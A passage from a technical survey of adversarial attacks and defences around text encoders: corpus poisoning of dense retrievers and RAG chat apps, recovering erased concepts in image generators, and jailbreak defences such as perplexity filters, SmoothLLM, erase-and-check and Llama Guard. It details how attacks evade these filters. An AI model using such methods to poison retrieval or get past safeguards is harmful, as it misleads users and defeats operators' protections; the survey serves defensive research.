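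Ben-Tov and Sharif also discard any trigger that would turn into different tokens when the encoder reads it as text. Several token sequences can produce the same string, so an attack without this check may optimise tokens that the encoder never receives. They found that omitting the check was a major reason for the older method's poor results on single queries.

One study tested nine encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. When the attacker knew the exact query, one planted passage always ranked first. When the attacker knew only the topic, ten planted passages (about one for every 880,000 genuine ones) reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine encoders. For queries on any subject, 100 planted passages reached the top 10 for only 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders.

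Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how often a passage would appear in search results if its embedding matched the target exactly, which someone with write access to the vector database might arrange. The real text reached most of that rate on every encoder. It may come this close because the attack tests real tokens at every step of its search and the target is a single vector.

Filters for unnatural text or unusually long embeddings caught the original passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif then added each filter's criterion to the attack's objective. On an encoder that uses cosine similarity, the attack kept most of its success against the text filter. On an encoder that uses the dot product, the limit on embedding length weakened the attack more, and the passages reached the top 10 for only 9.6% of queries.

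### Newer encoders

The encoders in these studies were mostly small. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) planted 50 passages in each collection to attack two older encoders, Contriever and BGE-M3, and six built from large language models. The attacker had full access to each encoder. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which a planted passage ranked in the top 20 results.

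| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the newer encoders resisted attack much better than Contriever, which many earlier studies had used. But Li and colleagues used a HotFlip attack of the kind that Ben-Tov and Sharif had outperformed. With their own attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif found a small Qwen3 encoder about as vulnerable as the average older one. GTE's zeros also don't mean that all GTE models are safe, since gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, the encoder whose filters lost most of their accuracy to a short suffix, is one of them.

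Both studies link vulnerability to embeddings that crowd around one direction. On MS MARCO, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between average passage similarity and attack success, but they had data for only seven encoders, most of which the attack hardly affected. They also trained a small Qwen3 encoder to spread its embeddings out, which cut the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139 on one collection. The encoder became no more stable when they misspelled or rephrased queries. They didn't test this version against planted passages, so it is unclear whether crowding causes the vulnerability.

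Passages written for one encoder worked on another less than 1% of the time for every pair of encoders that Li and colleagues tried. An attacker can instead query the target encoder directly. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, includes an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small that uses only the public API. The attacker appends triggers to ten malicious passages and compares their embeddings with the average embedding of the target queries.

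### When a language model reads the passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, a chat model receives the top search results along with the user's question and bases its answer on them. A planted passage must therefore both get retrieved and steer the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes how one of them, PoisonedRAG, uses a separate part of each passage for each purpose.

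Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this attack on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, with the seven Harry Potter books as its documents. They inserted ten passages with a negative message about Harry Potter at random places in the first book. They had optimised these passages earlier for a different collection and different queries. The chat model received three passages per question. For 13 of 20 questions, at least one of the three was planted, and 7 of the 20 answers turned negative. The same message without triggers was retrieved for one question and changed no answers. Twenty questions give only rough rates, but the results show that retrieving a planted passage doesn't guarantee control of the answer.

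Real systems also include steps that can break an attack. They cut long documents into chunks, which may separate the trigger from the message, and some reorder the results with a second model, called a reranker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that the success of existing attacks varied greatly with the chunk size and the reranker. An attack designed for both steps did substantially better. In the OpenWebUI test, the application's chunking often mixed the planted passages with text from the book, but most questions still retrieved a planted passage.

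### Training encoders to resist

An encoder's developers can also train it to keep a text's embedding stable under attack. *RobustEmbed*, by Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi (2023), builds on contrastive learning, which pulls two versions of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. For a sentence with embedding z and a second version z⁺, the basic loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j)/\tau)}$$

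where the sum covers z⁺ and the other sentences in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss focuses on the most similar ones. Rafiei Asl and colleagues use gradient steps to find small perturbations of the token embeddings that raise this loss. They then train the encoder to treat the perturbed version as another version of the same sentence. The success rate of BERTAttack, which replaces words with plausible alternatives, fell from 75.51% to 39.62%. The encoder also did slightly better on standard similarity tests.

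The gains for search are smaller. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a small E5 encoder in several ways, then edited irrelevant passages until they ranked first for a query. The table shows the average number of edits this took with HotFlip's gradient-guided token swaps and with simple changes such as typos and moved words. It also shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score. Search quality is scored out of 100.

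| Trained on | HotFlip edits | Simple edits | Score raised by unrelated sentence (%) | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 16.2 | 62.7 | 31.2 | 57.0 |
| Perturbed token embeddings | 17.4 | 80.2 | 28.2 | 58.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 18.4 | 66.4 | 30.2 | 56.8 |
| Simple edits | 20.3 | 161 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Inserted text | 16.0 | 63.8 | 10.2 | 57.0 |
| All four | 24.2 | 163 | 10.4 | 57.7 |

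HotFlip succeeded on every passage, however the encoder was trained. Training on perturbed embeddings gave the best search quality, but a HotFlip attacker needed only about one more edit to succeed. Each training method helped mostly against changes like those it used, although training on simple edits protected against HotFlip better than training on HotFlip's own swaps. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 edits per passage and warn that encoders look more robust than they are when the attacker is allowed fewer.

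Developers can also train an encoder on planted passages, if they can produce enough of them. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) generates such passages quickly by perturbing embeddings and turning them back into text. In preliminary tests, training on these passages lowered the attack's success without harming search. *RAGuard* (2026) fine-tunes an encoder to rank artificial poisoned passages below genuine ones, but its developers don't claim that the protection extends to other kinds of data. They add a second defence after the encoder in case the encoder fails.

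## Attacks on the text encoder of an image generator

An image generator also depends on a text encoder, but it uses the encoder's vectors to guide image generation instead of comparing them. Developers can train a generator to stop producing certain content, such as nudity or a particular artist's style, but attackers can often bring it back with an optimised vector. Some defences against this train the network that produces the image, while others train the text encoder.

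### How a prompt steers the picture

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe how Stable Diffusion uses the CLIP encoder's output, the conditioning vectors c. The image network Φ, which removes the noise, works on a compressed version of the picture, z, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. To train Φ, developers mix noise n into captioned pictures and make the network predict it:

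$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\|n-\Phi_\theta(z_t,c)\|_2^2$$

When it generates a picture, the network makes two predictions at each step t, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\Phi(z_t,c)=\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big(\Phi(z_t,c)-\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, α = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The picture then follows the prompt more closely.

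Concept erasure changes a trained generator so that prompts naming a concept no longer produce it, while other prompts still work. It costs far less than deleting pictures from the training data and starting again. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a common method, trains the network to give the following prediction for the concept's conditioning vectors cₑ:

$$\Phi_0(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big(\Phi_0(z_t,c_e)-\Phi_0(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

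Here Φ₀ is the original network. With η = 1, the target in the example is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the concept's name now pushes the picture away from it. Other methods map the concept to a similar one, so "grumpy cat" produces an ordinary cat.

### Why an erased concept can survive

ESD's loss covers only the conditioning vectors of the words the developer chose, and some other vectors may also produce the concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, therefore suspected that erasure works as a kind of input filtering, which stops certain words from producing the concept but leaves the network able to generate it.

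Suppose vectors have three coordinates and a generator draws a church whenever a vector's length is about 1. The word "church" gives (1, 0, 0). If the developer makes the network ignore the first coordinate, the word no longer produces a church. But (0.35, 0.94, 0) still does, because its remaining coordinates have a length of 0.94, although its cosine similarity to the word's vector is only 0.35. If the network ignored the second coordinate as well, (0, 0, 1) would still produce a church.

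In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They learned a series of token embeddings that all produced the same concept, then erased one of them. The others, whose cosine similarity to the erased one was between 0.6 and 1, stopped working too. They then searched again on the edited model and found an embedding that restored the concept. Its similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

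After several rounds of searching and erasing, Nguyen and colleagues went back to the original model and erased several of the embeddings they had found, all at once. A new search still succeeded 85.32% of the time after they erased two, but only 3.21% after they erased three. They conclude that a concept occupies a subspace (all the combinations of a few vectors) rather than a single point. They tested only five concepts, and a broad one like nudity may need more than three vectors.

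### Recovering a concept with a learned vector

Pham and colleagues searched for such vectors with textual inversion, a technique that people normally use to teach a generator a new word. The attacker collects a few pictures of the erased concept and writes a prompt with a placeholder token. The attacker then adjusts only that token's embedding v, so that the generator predicts the noise in the example pictures well:

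$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\|n-\Phi_\theta(z_t,T(v))\|_2^2$$

T(v) is the text encoder's output for the prompt containing v. The attacker has the weights and attacks the embedding directly. Pham and colleagues didn't let the attacker change the weights, because fine-tuning them on the example pictures would easily restore the concept.

Researchers attacked seven erasure methods from the first nine months of 2023, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures, 9.89% after erasure and 57.94% after the attack. The two methods that only steer generation, without changing the weights, erased the least. For the five that change the weights, average recognition rose from 3.5% after erasure to 50% after the attack. For two celebrities, recognition across all seven methods rose from 8.15% to 67.13%.

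The attack failed on some objects, although Pham and colleagues describe all seven methods as fully circumvented. Against the Forget-Me-Not method, it recovered no churches or English springers and almost no chain saws. The nudity results also need care, because the attack put the learned token in front of every prompt and so added nudity that the prompts alone would not have produced. Over 4,703 prompts, a detector found about 100 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 26 after erasure and 171 after the attack.

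A single vector can hold a lot of information, as Chen, Xu and colleagues showed for chat models, so a recovered picture might come more from the attacker's examples than from the generator. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small generators on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse on Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably absent from its training data. These results support the view that the erased models still held the concepts, but they don't show how much of each recovered picture came from the examples.

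### Text that imitates the concept

People who can only type a prompt need ordinary tokens that have a similar effect. Ring-A-Bell moves a safe prompt toward an unsafe one in embedding space, then looks for text whose embedding matches the result. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D add a few tokens in front of a prompt and use gradients from the image network to choose them. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks with five added tokens for nudity and objects and three for artists' styles.

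These are text attacks, even when the attacker needs the weights to find the prompt, because anyone can then type that prompt into a generator.

### Training the image network

*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) brought adversarial training to concept erasure. It uses PGD to search for a perturbation δ of the text encoder's output that makes the partly erased network draw the concept again. Each coordinate of δ can be at most 0.1. RACE then trains the image network to give ESD's target prediction for cₑ + δ instead of only for cₑ. To save computation, it searches at a single denoising step, which Kim and colleagues found can be enough to restore the concept in the finished picture.

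Compared with ESD alone, RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 80% to 47%. For Van Gogh's style, the rate fell from 36% to 4%, but for violence it fell only from 79% to 68%.

RACE also lowered the quality of the generated pictures. For the model with nudity erased, the FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, rose from 18.88 to 25.16. RACE damaged other concepts too. After it erased parachutes, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of pictures, compared with 57% after ESD. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the region around a concept's vectors overlaps with nearby concepts.

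### Training the text encoder

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares training the image network with training the text encoder. Its method, AdvUnlearn, puts a free vector in front of the prompt at the encoder's input and adjusts it in 30 gradient steps to bring the erased concept back. It then applies ESD's loss to the attacked prompt. A second loss term keeps the generator's predictions for 243 harmless prompts close to the original ones.

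The table shows UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity. "ESD with attacks" is the same adversarial training without the term for harmless prompts.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| ESD with attacks | Image network | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Image network | 64.79 | 19.88 |
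| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Applying ESD to the text encoder gave the lowest attack success rate, but its FID of 59.10 means that it badly damaged ordinary pictures, and a generator that draws poorly is hard to attack. The term for harmless prompts repaired most of the damage. On the image network it also removed much of the robustness, but on the encoder the attack still succeeded only 21.13% of the time. Pictures matched their prompts less well, however, with a CLIP score of 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ESD. AdvUnlearn is also slow to train, taking 1,170 minutes per concept against 72 for RACE, according to Yin and colleagues.

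*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder without using any attacks. A language model wrote 50 prompts describing explicit content and five harmless counterparts for each. A second network, the discriminator, learns to use the encoder's output vectors to classify prompts as explicit or harmless, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. A further loss term keeps the vectors for the harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

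The method rests on a bound on R, the probability that a prompt produces the concept:

$$R_{\text{concept}}\;\le\;R_{\text{harmless}}+\tfrac12\,d$$

Here d is twice the largest difference in how often a classifier, from a suitable family, outputs "yes" for the two kinds of prompt. Suppose that harmless prompts produce the concept 1% of the time and that the best classifier outputs "yes" for 60% of concept prompts and 56% of harmless ones. Then d is 0.08 and concept prompts produce the concept at most 5% of the time. But the bound applies to the average over the prompts in each group, and an attacker chooses unusual inputs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about attacks.

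TEA nevertheless did well in experiments. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompts from three text attacks succeeded 92.58% of the time on the original model and 1.14% with TEA, close to AdvUnlearn's 1.38%. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. The CLIP score, here multiplied by 100, fell from 31.45 to 30.72 on the older model and from 32.25 to 31.13 on the newer one. TEA's FID on the older model was 13.96, slightly better than AdvUnlearn's 14.37. These attacks all produce text prompts, so the results are only weak evidence of how well TEA resists learned vectors.

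### An encoder that tolerates typing errors

LEAF also trains the CLIP text encoder, but it doesn't erase anything. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, want the embedding of a text S to stay almost the same when someone changes a character:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{S_i':\,d(S_i,S_i')\le k}\;\|f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\|_2^2$$

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the encoder being trained, and d counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. In training, k is 1. The attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where this moves the embedding furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. LEAF rejects changes that create new English words, because new words could change the meaning.

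Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the encoder with Charmer, a stronger attack that also changes characters. On AG-News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, the original CLIP was 44.7% accurate after the attack changed one character, and LEAF raised this to 60.1%. LEAF slightly lowered accuracy on unchanged stories, from 74.4% to 73.9%. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where CLIP classifies photographs by comparing them with text labels, from 76.4% to 73.4%. With an image encoder trained to resist pixel attacks, LEAF raised AG-News accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.2%.

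When Charmer changed characters in ordinary captions, the image generator SDXL produced pictures that matched the original captions better with LEAF's encoders than with the standard ones. For two of five example captions, changing two characters made the standard model draw something completely different.

This stability covers small spelling changes, not arbitrary vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out swaps of whole tokens because these often change the meaning. LEAF doesn't make a generator refuse anything, and might help it draw a misspelled request for harmful content. If a concept has been erased from the image network, the same stability could be useful, because it would keep misspellings of the concept's name close to the vectors that no longer make the network draw it.

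Greater stability may also reduce privacy. When the researchers tried to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, they recovered 46.4% of the words with LEAF's encoder and 34.4% with the original.

### Learned vectors against the same defences

A text encoder that resists adversarial prompts can still be vulnerable to a learned vector. Yin and colleagues used both kinds of attack to try to generate nudity from models defended by their own method, S-GRACE, and by three others. S-GRACE trains the text encoder against perturbed token embeddings, which takes four minutes. STEREO trains the image network against vectors found by textual inversion. The table gives the success rates in percent.

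| Defence | Part trained | UnlearnDiffAtk (text) | Textual inversion (vector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Image network | 47.00 | 71.13 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 57.75 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 12.68 | 59.86 |
| STEREO | Image network | 30.99 | 5.63 |

S-GRACE did best against the text attack, but a learned vector still defeated it more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues measured a lower success rate for the learned vector against AdvUnlearn, 39.44%, but the learned vector beat UnlearnDiffAtk on all six concepts they tried. For Van Gogh's style, the learned vector succeeded 28% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 2%. They attribute the gap to the larger search space and note that textual inversion can represent objects that were absent from the generator's training data. Some of these successes may therefore not come from knowledge left in the model.

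STEREO shows that training can stop most learned vectors, but UnlearnDiffAtk, a text attack, succeeded against it more often than against AdvUnlearn or S-GRACE. This is possible because neither attack includes the other. Textual inversion learns one free vector for the whole concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk chooses several real tokens for each prompt. Estimates of how much STEREO reduces image quality also differ. Nguyen and colleagues report that its FID is nearly double that of ordinary erasure methods, while Yin and colleagues measured 15.70 for STEREO and 14.36 for ESD.

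### One encoder for several generators

Many generators share a text encoder, so a developer can train it once and install it in all of them. The protection carries over, but its strength depends on the image network. Zhang and colleagues moved AdvUnlearn's encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three other generators without further training. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20% on the very similar version 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper and from 83.10% to 42.96% on Protogen. Farashah and colleagues moved TEA's encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to another generator, FLUX.1-dev, and also found lower success rates.

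Defences in the text encoder do not help if the attacker can replace the encoder's output. The vectors from textual inversion enter at the encoder's input, so an encoder trained as a defence can still weaken their effect. But someone who controls the output can run a forbidden prompt through the original public CLIP encoder and give the resulting vectors to the image network. S-GRACE, TEA and the encoder version of AdvUnlearn leave that network unchanged, so it would still draw the forbidden concept. RACE would offer some protection, because it trains the image network on these vectors and others near them. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer could reinstall the original encoder, so encoder defences are most useful for services that accept only text.

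An attacker can also leave the text alone and choose the noise the picture starts from. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that an attack of this kind restored erased concepts more effectively than earlier attacks across eight erasure methods. *VisualErase* (2026) describes another attack that recovers erased concepts without any text. Both papers propose defences that act on how the model produces the picture, because a defence confined to the prompt's vectors doesn't cover these attacks.

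## Defences that act on the text

The operator of a chat model can inspect a user's text, rewrite it or randomise it before the model embeds it, without retraining anything. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested some of the simplest such defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used the GCG attack, which here searched for a suffix that stops the model from refusing.

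### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a perplexity filter relies on this. It takes the prompt's tokens x₁, …, xₙ, uses a language model to compute the probability of each token given the ones before it, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The filter blocks the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold. But a short gibberish suffix can go undetected in a long prompt. If 40 ordinary tokens average 3 and 10 gibberish tokens average 9, the whole prompt averages 4.2, which is below a threshold of 5. A windowed filter checks each run of, say, 10 tokens separately, so it would detect the gibberish, which averages 9.

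Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among unmodified harmful requests, so all of those requests passed the filter, which checks for odd text, not for harm. On five small models, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the plain filter let through 1% of them on one model and none on the others.

The plain filter also blocked 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%, rising to 16% with one of the models. Jain and colleagues thought that losing one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, nevertheless lists a low false-positive rate as an advantage of these filters. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes one remedy, a small classifier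 that considers the prompt's length as well as its perplexity.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the attack's loss. When Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG, they found it hard to lower both terms at once. With a small weight on perplexity, almost all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A larger weight made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, raising the success rate without a filter from 32% to 52% and the share of suffixes that passed a 10-token window from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues were surprised by the filter's resistance, because attacks on images usually overcome such filters easily. They warned that the text optimisers of the time might have been too weak, and that this could change.

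### Paraphrasing and retokenization

In a paraphrasing defence, a second language model rewrites the prompt, and the chat model receives only the new version. Rewriting should preserve the request but not the exact tokens that make the suffix work. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | No attack |
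|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca 7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's advantage on the first two models. It did little for Alpaca, which complies with harmful requests even without the attack. Alpaca's results improved slightly because the paraphraser sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request and returned an apology.

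Paraphrasing requires an extra model call for each prompt, and it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%. Occasionally the paraphraser answered the question instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna's reply then thanked the user for the information. An attacker can also look for a prompt that the paraphraser will turn into the adversarial one. Jain and colleagues did this with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, and it reproduced all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They had access to the paraphraser's weights and expected the attack to be harder without them.

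Retokenization is a gentler defence that keeps every character but splits the text into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Tokenizers normally build long tokens by merging short ones, and the defence skips a random share of these merges. The model then looks up different embeddings, which may break an attack that depends on a particular combination of tokens.

Skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The unusual tokens also seem to weaken refusals. Without any attack, the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered rose from 6% to 11%. Safety training mostly uses normally tokenized requests, so Jain and colleagues suggest including split tokens in it.

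### SmoothLLM's majority vote

Optimised suffixes are also fragile at the level of characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. Their defence works as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes a random q% of the characters in each, for example by replacing them with other random characters.
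2. The chat model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
3. The defence takes a majority vote and returns a random answer from the winning side.

If each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, independently of the others, the probability of a safe result is

$$P(\text{safe})=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For α = 0.8 and three copies, all three resist with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two resist with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The vote therefore resists with probability 0.896, which reduces the risk from 20% for a single copy to 10.4%. If α is below one half, voting increases the risk.

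Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% of the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random replacements, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%. The defence was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request in fluent prose until the target complies. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

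SmoothLLM multiplies the number of calls to the chat model by N, typically up to 20, and the judge has to process every answer. The typos it introduces also make the model less accurate on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this trade-off as unfavourable and replaces the random character changes with changes that preserve the meaning.

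### How much the votes add

SmoothLLM draws its random changes independently, so the formula is correct for one prompt if we know that prompt's α. In practice, researchers estimate α as an average over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Suppose that 80% of attacks fail on every altered copy and the other 20% succeed on every copy. A single copy then resists with an average probability of 0.8, and a vote does no better, however many copies it uses. The copies all contain the same request and go to the same model and judge, so they are likely to resist or fail together.

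Robey and colleagues avoided estimating α directly. They assumed that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, and calculated how often random changes would reach k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2, and found that success declines gradually. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

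where ASR is the attack success rate after k changes. It falls to 5% at about 5.5 characters, and the last term means that 1.3% of attacks succeed however many characters change. They therefore replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε".

In the paper's example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the prompt's characters at random. At least six of the changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time. With ε = 0.05, α is then at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93, and three copies would give a safe majority more than 98% of the time.

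This is more realistic than the original certificate, but the curve averages over many suffixes. If the remaining 5% comes mostly from a few suffixes that still work with typos, extra copies won't help against them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their assumption of relatively independent effects may fail for attacks that exploit particular linguistic structures.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the suffix being fragile. Its method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The method applies the filter to the full prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

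Suppose an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20. After 15 erasures, the filter sees exactly the original request. If it would have flagged that request on its own, erase-and-check must block the attacked prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are. For a set of harmful prompts P and any suffix s of at most d tokens,

$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check flags } P+s]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

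Kumar and colleagues can therefore certify the method by running the filter on harmful requests without any attack. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 such requests. A DistilBERT classifier, a much smaller model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. To cover a block inserted anywhere in the prompt, the method has to erase every run of up to d tokens. To cover tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to erase every subset of up to d tokens. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, the suffix version needs 21 checks, the insertion version needs 611, and the scattered version would need about 620 billion. With DistilBERT, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens.

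The guarantee doesn't cover longer additions or changes to the request itself. A reworded request is a different prompt, and erase-and-check is certain to catch it only if the filter labels it harmful. The guarantee also applies only to the filter's label, not to what the chat model would have answered.

Each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. In the suffix version, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%. Because most users are harmless, even these low error rates can make most flags false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 92% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag about 30,900 prompts in a million, of which 920 are harmful.

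Kumar and colleagues also tried versions that need less computation but give no guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in about 0.03 seconds. Another repeatedly removes whichever token most raises the harm score, and caught over 94% after nine rounds. Without any erasing, a 12-token suffix was enough to make DistilBERT classify every harmful prompt as safe. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well these versions would work against an attacker who knew about the erasing.

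### Classifiers for prompts and replies

A safety classifier reads a text and outputs a label or a probability of harm. Some classify a sentence embedding, while others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to recognise harmful content in conversations. The operator can apply a classifier to the prompt, before the chat model runs, or to the reply, before the user sees it. A prompt classifier must recognise a harmful request however the attacker disguises it. A reply classifier depends on the harm being visible in the answer, but its task is often easier because instructions must be readable to be useful. According to the 2024 review, checking the output is a very strong baseline if there is a reliable way to identify harm.

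In *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreaks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed Llama Guard in front of two chat models. The table shows the percentage of previously successful attacks that Llama Guard stopped, for seven of the 13 attack methods they tried.

| Attack | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Varies ready-made jailbreak templates | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Flip | Reorders the text | 96.1 | 94.9 |
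| CipherChat | Writes the request in a cipher | 89.7 | 22.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a harmless task | 59.3 | 27.3 |
| PAP | Uses persuasion | 33.4 | 35.9 |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request with a language model | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| ActorBreaker | Spreads the request over several turns | 21.2 | 51.6 |

Llama Guard did best against attacks with a recognisable format and worst against fluent requests that a person might write. It added 0.82 seconds per prompt and used about 15 GB of memory. It caused little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics and logic questions, but this is a weak test of false positives because such questions rarely sound dangerous. Questions about medicines or computer security would be a better test.

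High accuracy can also reflect an easy test. Mashaido and Das trained and tested their near-perfect detectors on sentences generated by the same template-based process. An attacker can use a disguise that this process never produced.

### Fluent and adaptive attacks

Attackers no longer depend on gibberish. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model to write fluent jailbreaks and tests them on three models that reason before answering. A perplexity filter made no difference to the jailbreaks' success rates, which were 96% to 98%. They still succeeded 75% to 85% of the time against SmoothLLM, 70% to 77% against erase-and-check and more than 70% against Llama Guard 3.

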